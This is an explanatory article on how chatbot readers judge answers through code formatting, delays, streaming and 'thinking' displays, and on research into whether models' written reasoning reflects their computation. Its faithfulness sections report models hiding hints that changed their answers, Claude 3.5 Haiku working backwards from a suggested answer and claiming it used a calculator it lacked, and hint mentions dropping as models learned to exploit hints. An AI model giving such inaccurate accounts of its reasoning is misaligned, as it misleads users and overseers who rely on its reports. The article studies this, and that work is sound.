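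Professional programmers have better ways to judge code than its appearance. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2024), Wang, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who used tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. To check the code, the developers worked through the logic, ran tests or consulted documentation. This could be slow. One developer spent half an hour finding an extra bracket in a long suggestion. Some still valued code that might not run, because they could edit it.

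Many chatbot users can't do this, or don't try. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which beginning programmers assumed a model's code was correct even after a warning that it might contain bugs. To someone who doesn't program, a code block may instead suggest that someone competent was involved, much like the unexplained equation in Eriksson's experiment.

None of these studies isolates the effect of code formatting. The spreadsheet users saw real calculations, the developers evaluated code they intended to use, and the chat logs rarely show whether anyone believed the output. An experiment could show people the same right and wrong answers as plain sentences, in code blocks, and below code with the label "Output:". Participants would then need to judge separately whether each answer was right and whether a program had produced it, because a reader might correctly accept €6,584.05 while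 wrongly believing that the line of Python above it had run.

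## Delays, streaming text and "thinking" displays

Readers also notice how a reply arrives. If the savings balance of €6,584.05 appears after a pause, after a "Thinking" label, or at the end of a sentence displayed word by word, a reader could take that as a sign that the system worked on the answer. But a wait can come from extra computation, a busy server or a designer's decision, and these often look the same on the screen.

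### Watching a website work

In 2004, Kruger and colleagues described the effort heuristic, people's tendency to judge the quality of something by how much effort seems to have gone into it. People rated a poem more highly when they were told the poet had spent 18 hours on it rather than 4, and paintings showed a similar effect. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, they confirmed the result for paintings, but one attempt with the poem failed and a revised attempt gave mixed results.

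Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested whether visible effort also makes a website seem better. They had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel site, which showed everyone the same flights and prices. Most people waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the airline sites the service was supposedly searching and the fares it had "found". On a seven-point scale, people who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, with or without the list.

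In a second experiment, 118 people tried two sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, those shares were 42% and 23%. Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion, because the appearance of work alone raises the value people place on a service.

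The amount of work seemed to matter less than watching it. In one experiment, some people saw a list of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait, and others watched the search itself. Those who saw the list believed the service had searched more sites (53 on average, compared with 28), yet they valued it less. In another experiment, searching 36 sites rather than 3 made no reliable difference to the service's perceived value, although people who could watch the search rated the service 4.65 with 3 sites and 5.16 with 36. With only 116 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

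### When slowness counts against a machine

People can also judge an algorithm's predictions to be less accurate, and be less willing to rely on them, when the predictions arrive slowly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports this effect in seven studies with 1,928 people. In the same studies, people judged human predictions to be more accurate when they arrived slowly.

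Efendić and colleagues explain the difference by how hard the task seems. People take slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms, but they think prediction is hard for humans, so effort should improve the result, and easy for algorithms, so effort shouldn't make much difference.

In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) prompted some people to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. The idea people had in mind affected what they inferred from an artist's effort. A chatbot user may likewise interpret the same pause differently depending on the task. A twenty-second pause might seem suspicious for an interest calculation, which any computer can do at once, but reassuring for advice on whether to move savings.

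### Two, nine or twenty seconds

A chatbot experiment gave some support to the idea that a pause suggests thought. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 American adults complete three tasks with GPT-4o, such as writing a slogan or advising a coworker. Each reply began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and then streamed at 25 tokens per second for everyone.

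The software sent each request to the model immediately, then held back the text until the assigned time had passed, so the extra wait involved no extra computation. Participants saw a pulsing cursor but no "thinking" label.

After the three tasks, participants rated the replies on seven-point scales. The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. The 2-second group's rating was reliably lower than the 9-second group's (p = .008) and the 20-second group's (p = .040), by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. The 9-second and 20-second groups did not reliably differ.

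The evidence on usefulness is weaker. The 9-second group rated the replies more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 and 6.19, p = .021), but the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either. The abstract nevertheless describes the 2-second replies as less useful than those after either longer wait. The researchers tested seven ratings, so one result this strong could easily be due to chance. Wait length had no detectable effect on trust, clarity, relevance or how well the model seemed to understand the task.

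Among the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing, while about 45% said it made little or no difference. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and one in the 20-second group wrote that "the response time made me question if my internet cut off".

A delay might also help readers by giving them time to think. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) suggest that a fast response may be the wrong goal when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to grant parole. Tan and colleagues did not test whether waiting helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because their participants were not judging answers known to be right or wrong.

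### Identical words, streamed or shown at once

The strongest evidence that delivery affects judgments comes from compar:IA, a public website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models side by side, and can vote for one or call them equal. In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a period when chance partly determined how the replies appeared.

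In March 2026, the site began storing recent replies to save money. When someone entered an opening prompt that a model had already answered, the software chose at random whether to have the model generate a fresh reply, which streamed onto the screen as it was produced, or to replay a stored reply from the same model to the same prompt. The developers meant replays to look like streaming, but a server flaw cut the pauses short. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for fresh replies to the same set of prompts.

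Slow answers usually differ from fast ones in other ways. Hard questions, for example, tend to produce longer answers, which take more time to generate. The random draw let Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing fresh and replayed answers to the same prompt. Among votes that picked a winner, replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 34. The site's designers had expected faster answers to have an advantage, if anything.

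Different wording does not explain the result. Among the 265 stored texts that received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed all at once, the same text won on average 57% of its votes when streamed and 29% when replayed. This comparison was not fully randomized, because many of the streamed appearances took place before there was a stored copy to replay. For the 44 texts whose appearances were all randomly assigned, the gap was similar, at about 28 points, but less certain.

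Voters could also attach labels to their choices. The table shows how a replay changed the use of four of them, in percentage points.

| Label | Compared with a fresh answer to the same prompt | Compared with the identical text, streamed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Useful | −6.3 | −9.1 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

The increase in "incorrect" is striking because voters gave an answer this label only about 6% of the time overall. But they may not have believed that any particular statement was false. The labels were optional, and someone who already disliked an answer may have picked a label to justify the vote.

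Part of the penalty came from the contrast between the two sides of the screen. The thumbs-up rate for a replay was 3.0 percentage points lower when the answer beside it was streaming, but only 1.4 points lower when both answers were replays. When both were fresh, answers received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. An ordinary chatbot shows one reply at a time, so the effect there may be smaller.

The prompts were also unusual, since the software could replay an answer only if someone had recently asked the same thing. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers eligible for a replay. The effect may not be the same size for someone asking a chatbot about their own savings.

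### Effort or easier reading

The experiment can't show why people preferred streamed answers. A replay changes how fast the text appears, whether the reader sees it unfold, and how much time they have to follow it. People may have thought less work went into an answer that appeared at once, as the labor illusion predicts. They may also have found a sudden block of text harder to follow and skimmed it.

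Other research that Chen and colleagues describe gives both explanations some support. In one experiment, people accepted AI replies more readily when the text appeared word by word instead of line by line, apparently because they felt more immersed. In another, people gave the highest quality ratings to text that appeared slightly faster than their normal reading speed, which was also the pace they found most comfortable.

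Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether readers prefer unfolding text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. Everyone would see the same answer over the same total time, but for some readers it would unfold at a readable pace, and for others most of it would arrive in a final burst. The researchers would tell half the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If this weakened the preference, perceived effort would be a likely cause, but if the preference persisted, easier reading would be a better explanation.

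Readers may also have suspected that an instant reply was a stock answer, and on this site they would often have been right. Three quarters of stored answers finished within 1.1 seconds, compared with at most a quarter of fresh ones, so a stored answer was at least three times as likely to finish that fast. But speed was evidence only about whether the model had generated the answer for this visitor. It didn't suggest the answer was incorrect, because the same words were just as accurate when they streamed.

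### Slow answers that stream

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people give a streamed answer more credit when it takes longer. They first adjusted for the model and the length of its answer and reasoning text. To isolate delays unrelated to the visitor's question, they then used the delays other visitors experienced with the same model on the same day, which mostly reflect how busy the servers were.

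In 80,205 decisive votes, answers that took longer to arrive were not detectably more likely to win. The estimated effect of doubling the wait ranged from a 5.4-percentage-point drop in win rate to a 1.4-point rise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Answers with 2.7 times as much text won about 14 percentage points more often, but length was not randomly assigned, so some of that advantage may reflect better content.

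Waiting made visitors less likely to ask a second question. They asked one in 23% of conversations, and each doubling of the wait lowered that figure by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million replies from the WildChat collection. People may also stop because they have what they need, but server delays shouldn't make that more likely.

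### A pane that "thinks"

Many chatbots show a display while the user waits. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about difficult feelings. Two of the three groups saw an animated pane showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before its suggestion appeared. The third group saw no pane.

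The text in the pane came from a separate prompt for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions, and was not a record of how GPT-4o produced its suggestion. One group saw panes that emphasised emotional support, and another saw panes that emphasised expertise. In a typical expertise pane, the chatbot promised "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies", although nothing in the set-up required it to consult any studies. The prompt for the suggestion was the same for all three groups.

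People who saw the expertise pane gave the chatbot an average of 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 for those who saw no pane. The emotional pane made the chatbot seem warmer and more empathetic. Neither pane reliably changed ratings of the chatbot's competence, which averaged between 5.19 and 5.58 on a seven-point scale.

Some participants took the display as evidence that the chatbot was working. One wrote that it "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Others had expected more after seeing the display, and one complained that "the effort displayed did not match the outcome".

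The experiment does not clearly separate the effect of the display from the effect of the wait, because the group without a pane had no equivalent five-second pause with a blank screen. The wording must have had some effect, since the two panes lasted equally long but people found the chatbot more emotionally responsive after the emotional one. The difference in trust could come from the wording, the animation, the pause or some combination. The suggestions also concerned personal problems, so the result may not carry over to calculations, where readers might care less about a chatbot's stated intentions.

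### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different things. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word but kept the later pace the same. The replays on compar:IA removed the visible streaming, while busy servers lengthened the total time of answers that still streamed. The travel site added something to watch during the wait. A nine-second pause before a reply could therefore make it seem more thoughtful, even if streaming it over 40 seconds instead of 20 does not.

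When people gave credit for apparent work, they did not give more for a longer wait. Thoughtfulness ratings were no higher after 20 seconds than after 9, and the travel site's ratings tended to fall as the wait grew, even when people could watch it search. This may be because people look for some sign of work and then lose patience, but no study has varied the opening pause, the pace of the text and the display together.

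The studies also measured different outcomes. Thoughtfulness, value and trust are not the same as accuracy, and a vote between two answers can't show the effect of a delay that is the same for both. Efendić and colleagues asked about accuracy, but for predictions, which people think are easy for an algorithm. Their result may be the best guide to how people would react to a slow answer to a multiplication problem, while the chatbot experiments are more relevant to advice and writing.

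### When time tracks computation

Because a language model runs once for each token, more tokens usually mean both more computation and more time. If the model uses no tools and generates text at a steady speed, the total time is approximately:

$$\text{total time} = \text{initial wait} + \frac{\text{reasoning tokens} + \text{answer tokens}}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

The initial wait includes queueing, sending the request to the server and processing the prompt. In the WildChat logs, a reply twice as long as another from the same model in the same month took about 50% longer.

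Suppose a model generates 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning text and then a 300-token answer, at 100 tokens per second. The user waits 30 seconds, then watches the answer stream for 3 seconds. Now suppose another model generates only the same 300-token answer, at the same speed, after the request has spent 30 seconds in a queue. The user sees the same pause and the same streaming, even though the second model generated one-eleventh as many tokens.

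GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still thinking, so the first word doesn't always mark the end of the reasoning. The speed of the text is also an unreliable sign of how much computation each word took. In speculative decoding, for example, a smaller model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, which makes the text appear faster.

Even when a long wait comes from more tokens, the answer may not be more likely to be right. In the *U-Space* results, reasoning texts that led to wrong answers tended to be longer. A quick answer may also have been computed, since GPT-5.5 could multiply four-digit numbers with no written steps. When the model uses a program instead, the multiplication takes negligible time, and most of the added wait comes from generating the request, sending it and generating a reply from the result.

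Sometimes another person's question causes the delay. Until October 2026, a fault in compar:IA's server held up other visitors' requests when one model was slow to respond, so someone asking for the capital of France could have waited because another visitor had asked for an essay.

Companies can also add delays on purpose. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might slow down some replies, though they warn that users may mistake the pause for deeper reasoning. Chen and colleagues argue against adding delays to make answers seem more thoughtful, because longer waits did not gain answers any votes and discouraged follow-up questions. They do support testing whether stored answers should appear at a readable pace. That could make an answer easier to follow, but it would hide one of the few visible signs that the answer was retrieved from storage.

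How strongly a long wait indicates long reasoning depends on conditions users can't see, such as server traffic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of replies with long reasoning text take more than 20 seconds, compared with 15% of other replies. A wait of more than 20 seconds then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of long reasoning. If heavy traffic raises those shares to 90% and 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5.

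## Whether written reasoning reflects the model's computation

A long wait may mean that a model generated a lot of reasoning text, but that text may not describe how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Close reading can't establish faithfulness, because different computations can lead to the same written steps. Researchers instead change the prompt or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activity.

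### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation can differ from its computation even for a two-digit sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, calculates that 36 + 59 is 95 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced much of the network with a more readable approximation made of parts they call features. Each feature responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as a number ending in 9, so the researchers could see which properties led to the answer.

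Two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a sum near 92. The other found the exact last digit, using something like a memorised addition table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit feature affected the output. It was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where finding the year, 1995, meant adding 36 to 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

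When the researchers asked the model how it got 95 for 36 + 59, it described the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. This is partly right, since the network did look up 6 + 9, but in the trace the tens digit came from the rough estimate, not a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learns to add through a separate process, so its explanation need not match the method it used.

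The model gave its explanation after answering 95, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning text that comes before an answer can influence it, because the model uses that text as input. This example is therefore good evidence against trusting a model's account of what it has just done, but weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

The researchers say the tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and propose that these models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating it. The two accounts may be compatible, because a helix can represent both a number's last digit, which repeats as you count up, and its size, which keeps increasing.

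Errors can also suggest that a model isn't carrying digits. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models look only one digit ahead when they add. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and so produces another carry. A model that looks no further than the tens column gets 4 + 5 = 9, which isn't enough to determine whether the first digit should be 3 or 4. Someone working from right to left would already have the carry.

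### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether reasoning text leaves out something important by asking a model the same question with and without a hint. They look for cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, then check whether its text mentions the hint. For 36 + 59, the hint might be a remark that a professor got 105. If the model answers 95 without the remark and 105 with it, but its text contains only column addition, the text has left out the reason for the change.

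Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased prompts, for example by suggesting an answer from a supposed expert, and found that models followed biases their explanations never mentioned. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length was not a sign that the hint had been disclosed. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

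Those low rates don't apply to every model. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of reasoning texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

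Counting acknowledgements involves judgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. Acknowledgement rates can also depend heavily on the kind of hint. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

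Young's most relevant result for chatbot users compares the reasoning text with the reply. A keyword search found signs that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of replies. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but replies may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, someone who saw only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

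Lindsey and colleagues traced inside the model how a hint shaped its written working. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem whose last step was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value, for an angle in radians, is about 0.755.) When the researchers suggested a different answer, the working changed to match it. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which the model could calculate, it reached the right answer regardless of the hint.

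When given no hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine, but it had no calculator. The researchers saw no sign of a real calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one.

### Cutting and altering the steps

Another test changes the reasoning text but not the question. Suppose a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before answering 95. Researchers could stop it after that line and ask for the answer, delete the line, or change 15 to 16 and let the model continue. If it then answers 96, the line influenced the answer. If it still answers 95, it either didn't need the line or corrected the mistake.

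*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied several such tests to a large Anthropic model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question said that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television, and that 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two percentages and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning text, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The correct answer was slightly closer to 6%, so the altered line had led the model away from it.

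How much the model depended on its reasoning text varied widely by task. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning text changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% for algebra word problems. On most tasks, larger models depended on the text less, and models also depended on it less for easier addition problems. Replacing the text with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra tokens alone did not explain why reasoning helped.

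Newer models give a similar result for length. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models answer the same questions repeatedly, then compared shorter and longer texts that followed the same plan. For most of the reasoning models, the longer texts were no more accurate. Long texts often go with wrong answers, but this link nearly disappeared in the comparison, which suggests that it arises because models write more on difficult attempts. In the few cases where length did help, the extra words tended to include checks as well as more explanation.

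Question difficulty affects how much a model depends on its written steps. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly. They altered one step of the model's reasoning, removed everything after it, and had the model continue.

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
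| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The table alone can't show that difficulty caused the differences, because the researchers altered numbers in the school maths and statements in the other two sets. They then tested the missing combinations. Altered statements in school maths misled the model 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in harder arithmetic misled it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty evidently mattered much more than the kind of alteration.

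Alternatively, the model's answers to hard questions may be less stable, so any disturbance might change them. Jia and Mu found that when the model went wrong, its continuation reused more of the altered step's wording than when it recovered. This suggests that the step's content often mattered, though some errors may have come from the disturbance itself. The figure for hard reasoning is also uncertain, because human annotators reclassified 40% of one group of those errors as cases where the model had ignored the altered step.

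Jia and Mu call a step "load-bearing" if it constrains what the model writes next, and distinguish this from faithfulness. If changing "6 + 9 = 15" to "6 + 9 = 16" leads the model to write 96, the step is load-bearing, but the test doesn't show what happened inside the model when it wrote the original 15.

### Reading the answer before it appears in the text

A model may reach an answer well before its reasoning text states one. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to detect this. Partway through the reasoning, the probe predicts the eventual answer from the model's activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce as it processes text. If 36 + 59 were a multiple-choice question, the probe might predict 95 before the text showed any addition.

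The probe was compared with two other methods. In one, the model was interrupted and made to answer immediately. In the other, a second model read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, it indicated. If the probe or the interrupted model gave the eventual answer much earlier than the second model could find it in the text, the text had lagged behind the model's computation.

The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of questions. The easier set, from MMLU, mostly required recalling facts, and the harder set, GPQA-Diamond, covered graduate-level science. On the easier questions, the probe was highly accurate from the start, and the second model caught up only later. On the harder questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

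One of the easier questions was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed at about the point where R1 noted a difference between Python 2 and Python 3.

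The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy changed as the text went on. A difference of 0 means that they changed at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Even on the harder questions, stopping R1 once the probe was 80% confident kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens, so much of the text there was unnecessary too.

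Boppana and colleagues call text that continues after the model is confident "performative". Their experiment shows only that the text did not reveal an answer the model had reached early, not that the model intended to impress anyone, as the word could suggest. The gap may also be partly due to the second model, which the researchers had told to give no answer when the text was insufficient.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where a model settles on its final answer. They stopped three models after each sentence of reasoning, made them answer, and recorded their confidence. They kept only texts where the reasoning had made a large difference, which excluded questions the models could have answered at once.

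Confidence usually rose in one large jump. For the smaller OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence that produces this jump the commitment boundary. This sentence tended to come 13% to 23% of the way through the text in Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model family than on the task, so a long stretch of text after the answer has settled can have causes other than an easy question.

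Text before the boundary often recorded real uncertainty. Texts with one or more confident wrong guesses along the way were more than twice as long as texts that went straight to the final answer. When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem several times, it repeated many of the same wrong guesses.

The researchers also altered numbers on each side of the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the final answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. Changing half the numbers lowered these shares to 27% and 72%. The later text therefore mattered much less, but changing half its numbers still altered the answer in more than a quarter of runs.

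After the boundary, the models often wrote that they were rechecking their work, but this rarely affected the answer. This is not very surprising, because if a late check had overturned the answer, the largest jump towards the final answer, and so the boundary, would probably have come after the check. The models may still have been checking when the answer stayed the same, as a person does who goes over a sum and finds no mistake.

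### When the model just reads the answer line

A test that alters reasoning text can give a misleading result if the text states the answer. Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 95". If researchers change 15 to 16 earlier in the working but leave that line unchanged, a model can copy the 95. If they alter that line, the answer may change even though no calculation took place there.

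Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this problem with school maths solutions from GSM8K. Altering the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, from 97% to 21%. After Garcia removed the answer line and left the rest of the working in place, the same kind of alteration lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, a drop about 19 times smaller. The large drop therefore depended mostly on the answer line, though a researcher could easily have taken it as evidence that the important calculations were near the end.

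Garcia then combined right and wrong working with right and wrong answer lines.

| Working | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 95% |
| Right | Wrong | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% |

The answer line influenced the models' answers far more than the working did, although correct working somewhat reduced the effect of a wrong line. This influence was much weaker in larger models. When correct working ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen 2.5-7B never gave the right answer, but Qwen 2.5-32B did so 94% of the time.

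Even removing the line can distort a test. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a statement that the model would verify the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then reversed the sign of 94 out of 100 answers. A different replacement sentence did not cause this problem.

These models were reading solutions from a benchmark instead of generating their own, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning text is useless while a model writes it. In separate tests, Garcia found that models generating their own text had settled on an answer early less than 5% of the time.

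Some of the other studies are less vulnerable to this problem. When Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, the model rewrote everything after it, including any statement of the answer. Jia and Mu also removed the later text. One of their alterations contained an explicit wrong answer, but error rates were broadly similar across the kinds of alteration within each set of questions, so that alteration alone can't explain the effect of difficulty.

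Studies that delete a single sentence are harder to interpret. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports the effect of removing one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. For Kimi K2.5 on school maths, this changed the answer only 1.4% of the time, even though reasoning step by step had raised its accuracy from 2% to 96%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the steps provide a useful structure but are interchangeable. The answer may also have stayed the same because the remaining sentences often repeated the deleted result or stated the answer.

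### Unmentioned hints and redundant steps

Reasoning text that leaves out a hint the model used is incomplete, but the steps it does contain may still have affected the answer. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a model might use its written steps to rule out two of the four options, then choose between the other two because of a hint it never mentions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its checks replaces texts that fail the hint test with three dots, and if the answer changes, the text was contributing to the original answer.

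A written step can also affect the answer without accurately describing how the model produced it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 0.8 for the cosine, it presented a number derived from the hint as though it had calculated the cosine. The next step multiplied that number by 5, so 0.8 may well have helped produce the final 4. Altering the step in a test might therefore change the answer, even though the text was wrong about where the number came from.

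A written step can accurately describe a model's computation even when the model doesn't need to write it. If a network added 36 and 59 internally by carrying a 1, and then wrote that it had carried a 1, deleting that line might leave the answer at 95 even though the line was true. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that reasoning can be faithful even if a model generates it after its conclusion is fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying was inaccurate because it didn't match the trace of the model's internal computation, not because the answer came first.

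Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) separate faithfulness from efficiency in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, so written reasoning that includes a dead end the model actually followed counts as faithful but inefficient. They judge faithfulness by whether the earlier steps that influence each new step are also the ones that logically support it. On this measure, unfaithfulness was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was right.

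Tests of models' internals also reveal omissions in written reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified concepts that were active inside five models both when the models answered directly and when they reasoned first. Removing these concepts made the models' answers less probable, which suggests that the answers depended on them. In a case study, some of the important concepts were missing from the written reasoning.

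### What a reader can learn from the text

Backtracking is some evidence that a model is uncertain. In R1's answers to the easier questions, Boppana and colleagues counted the steps where the model reconsidered something, backed up or announced a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in answers where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other answers, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. About 59% of answers were in the less confident group, so a reader who checked one random step and found a reconsideration would raise the probability that the answer was in that group from 59% to about 76%.

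The link between written reconsiderations and shifts in the model's internal answer is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts, but they also appeared in the confident responses, at a little under half the rate. They sometimes came before a shift and sometimes after one, depending on the model and the questions. The results on the commitment boundary also suggest that a late "let me check that again" often comes after the answer has settled.

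Even a real change of mind doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. It suggests the question was difficult for the model, which could be a reason for more caution.

The count of backtracking steps comes from R1's full reasoning text, so it doesn't apply to the summaries that ChatGPT and Claude display. A summary may leave out a reconsideration or a hint, or make a confused attempt look orderly.

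Difficulty is a more useful guide, because models tend to depend more on their written steps when a question is hard for them. A mistake in those steps is then more likely to carry through to the answer, so they are more worth checking. For an easy sum like 36 + 59, neat steps are almost no evidence of how the model got 95.

Readers may misjudge which questions are hard for a model. Multiplying 4,827 by 6,593 is tedious for a person, so readers may assume that a model needed the four neat rows of partial products it wrote, though GPT-5.5 can usually find the answer without them.

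## Whether readers can find the steps that matter

Readers of a reasoning text may also misjudge which of its sentences influenced the model. Finding those sentences is a different skill from finding errors. Suppose a problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The answer is 540 metres. A reader who sees "3 × 3 = 6" in the working can spot the mistake with arithmetic alone, but can't use arithmetic to work out which sentence led the model to write the next one.

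### Picking the influential sentence

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can find the sentences that influenced a model. The 80 participants were all university graduates and native English speakers. Each answered 50 questions about reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 school maths problems, all of which the models solved correctly.

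Each question showed the text up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one whose removal would make the model write something different in place of the target. As a hint, they saw how the replacement would begin.

To find which sentences influenced a later target sentence, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the others, and had the model write the target again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling could not affect the result. Another language model then rated the similarity of the old and new target sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and set aside the rest. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again.

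Participants picked the influential sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who already knew about reasoning text. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

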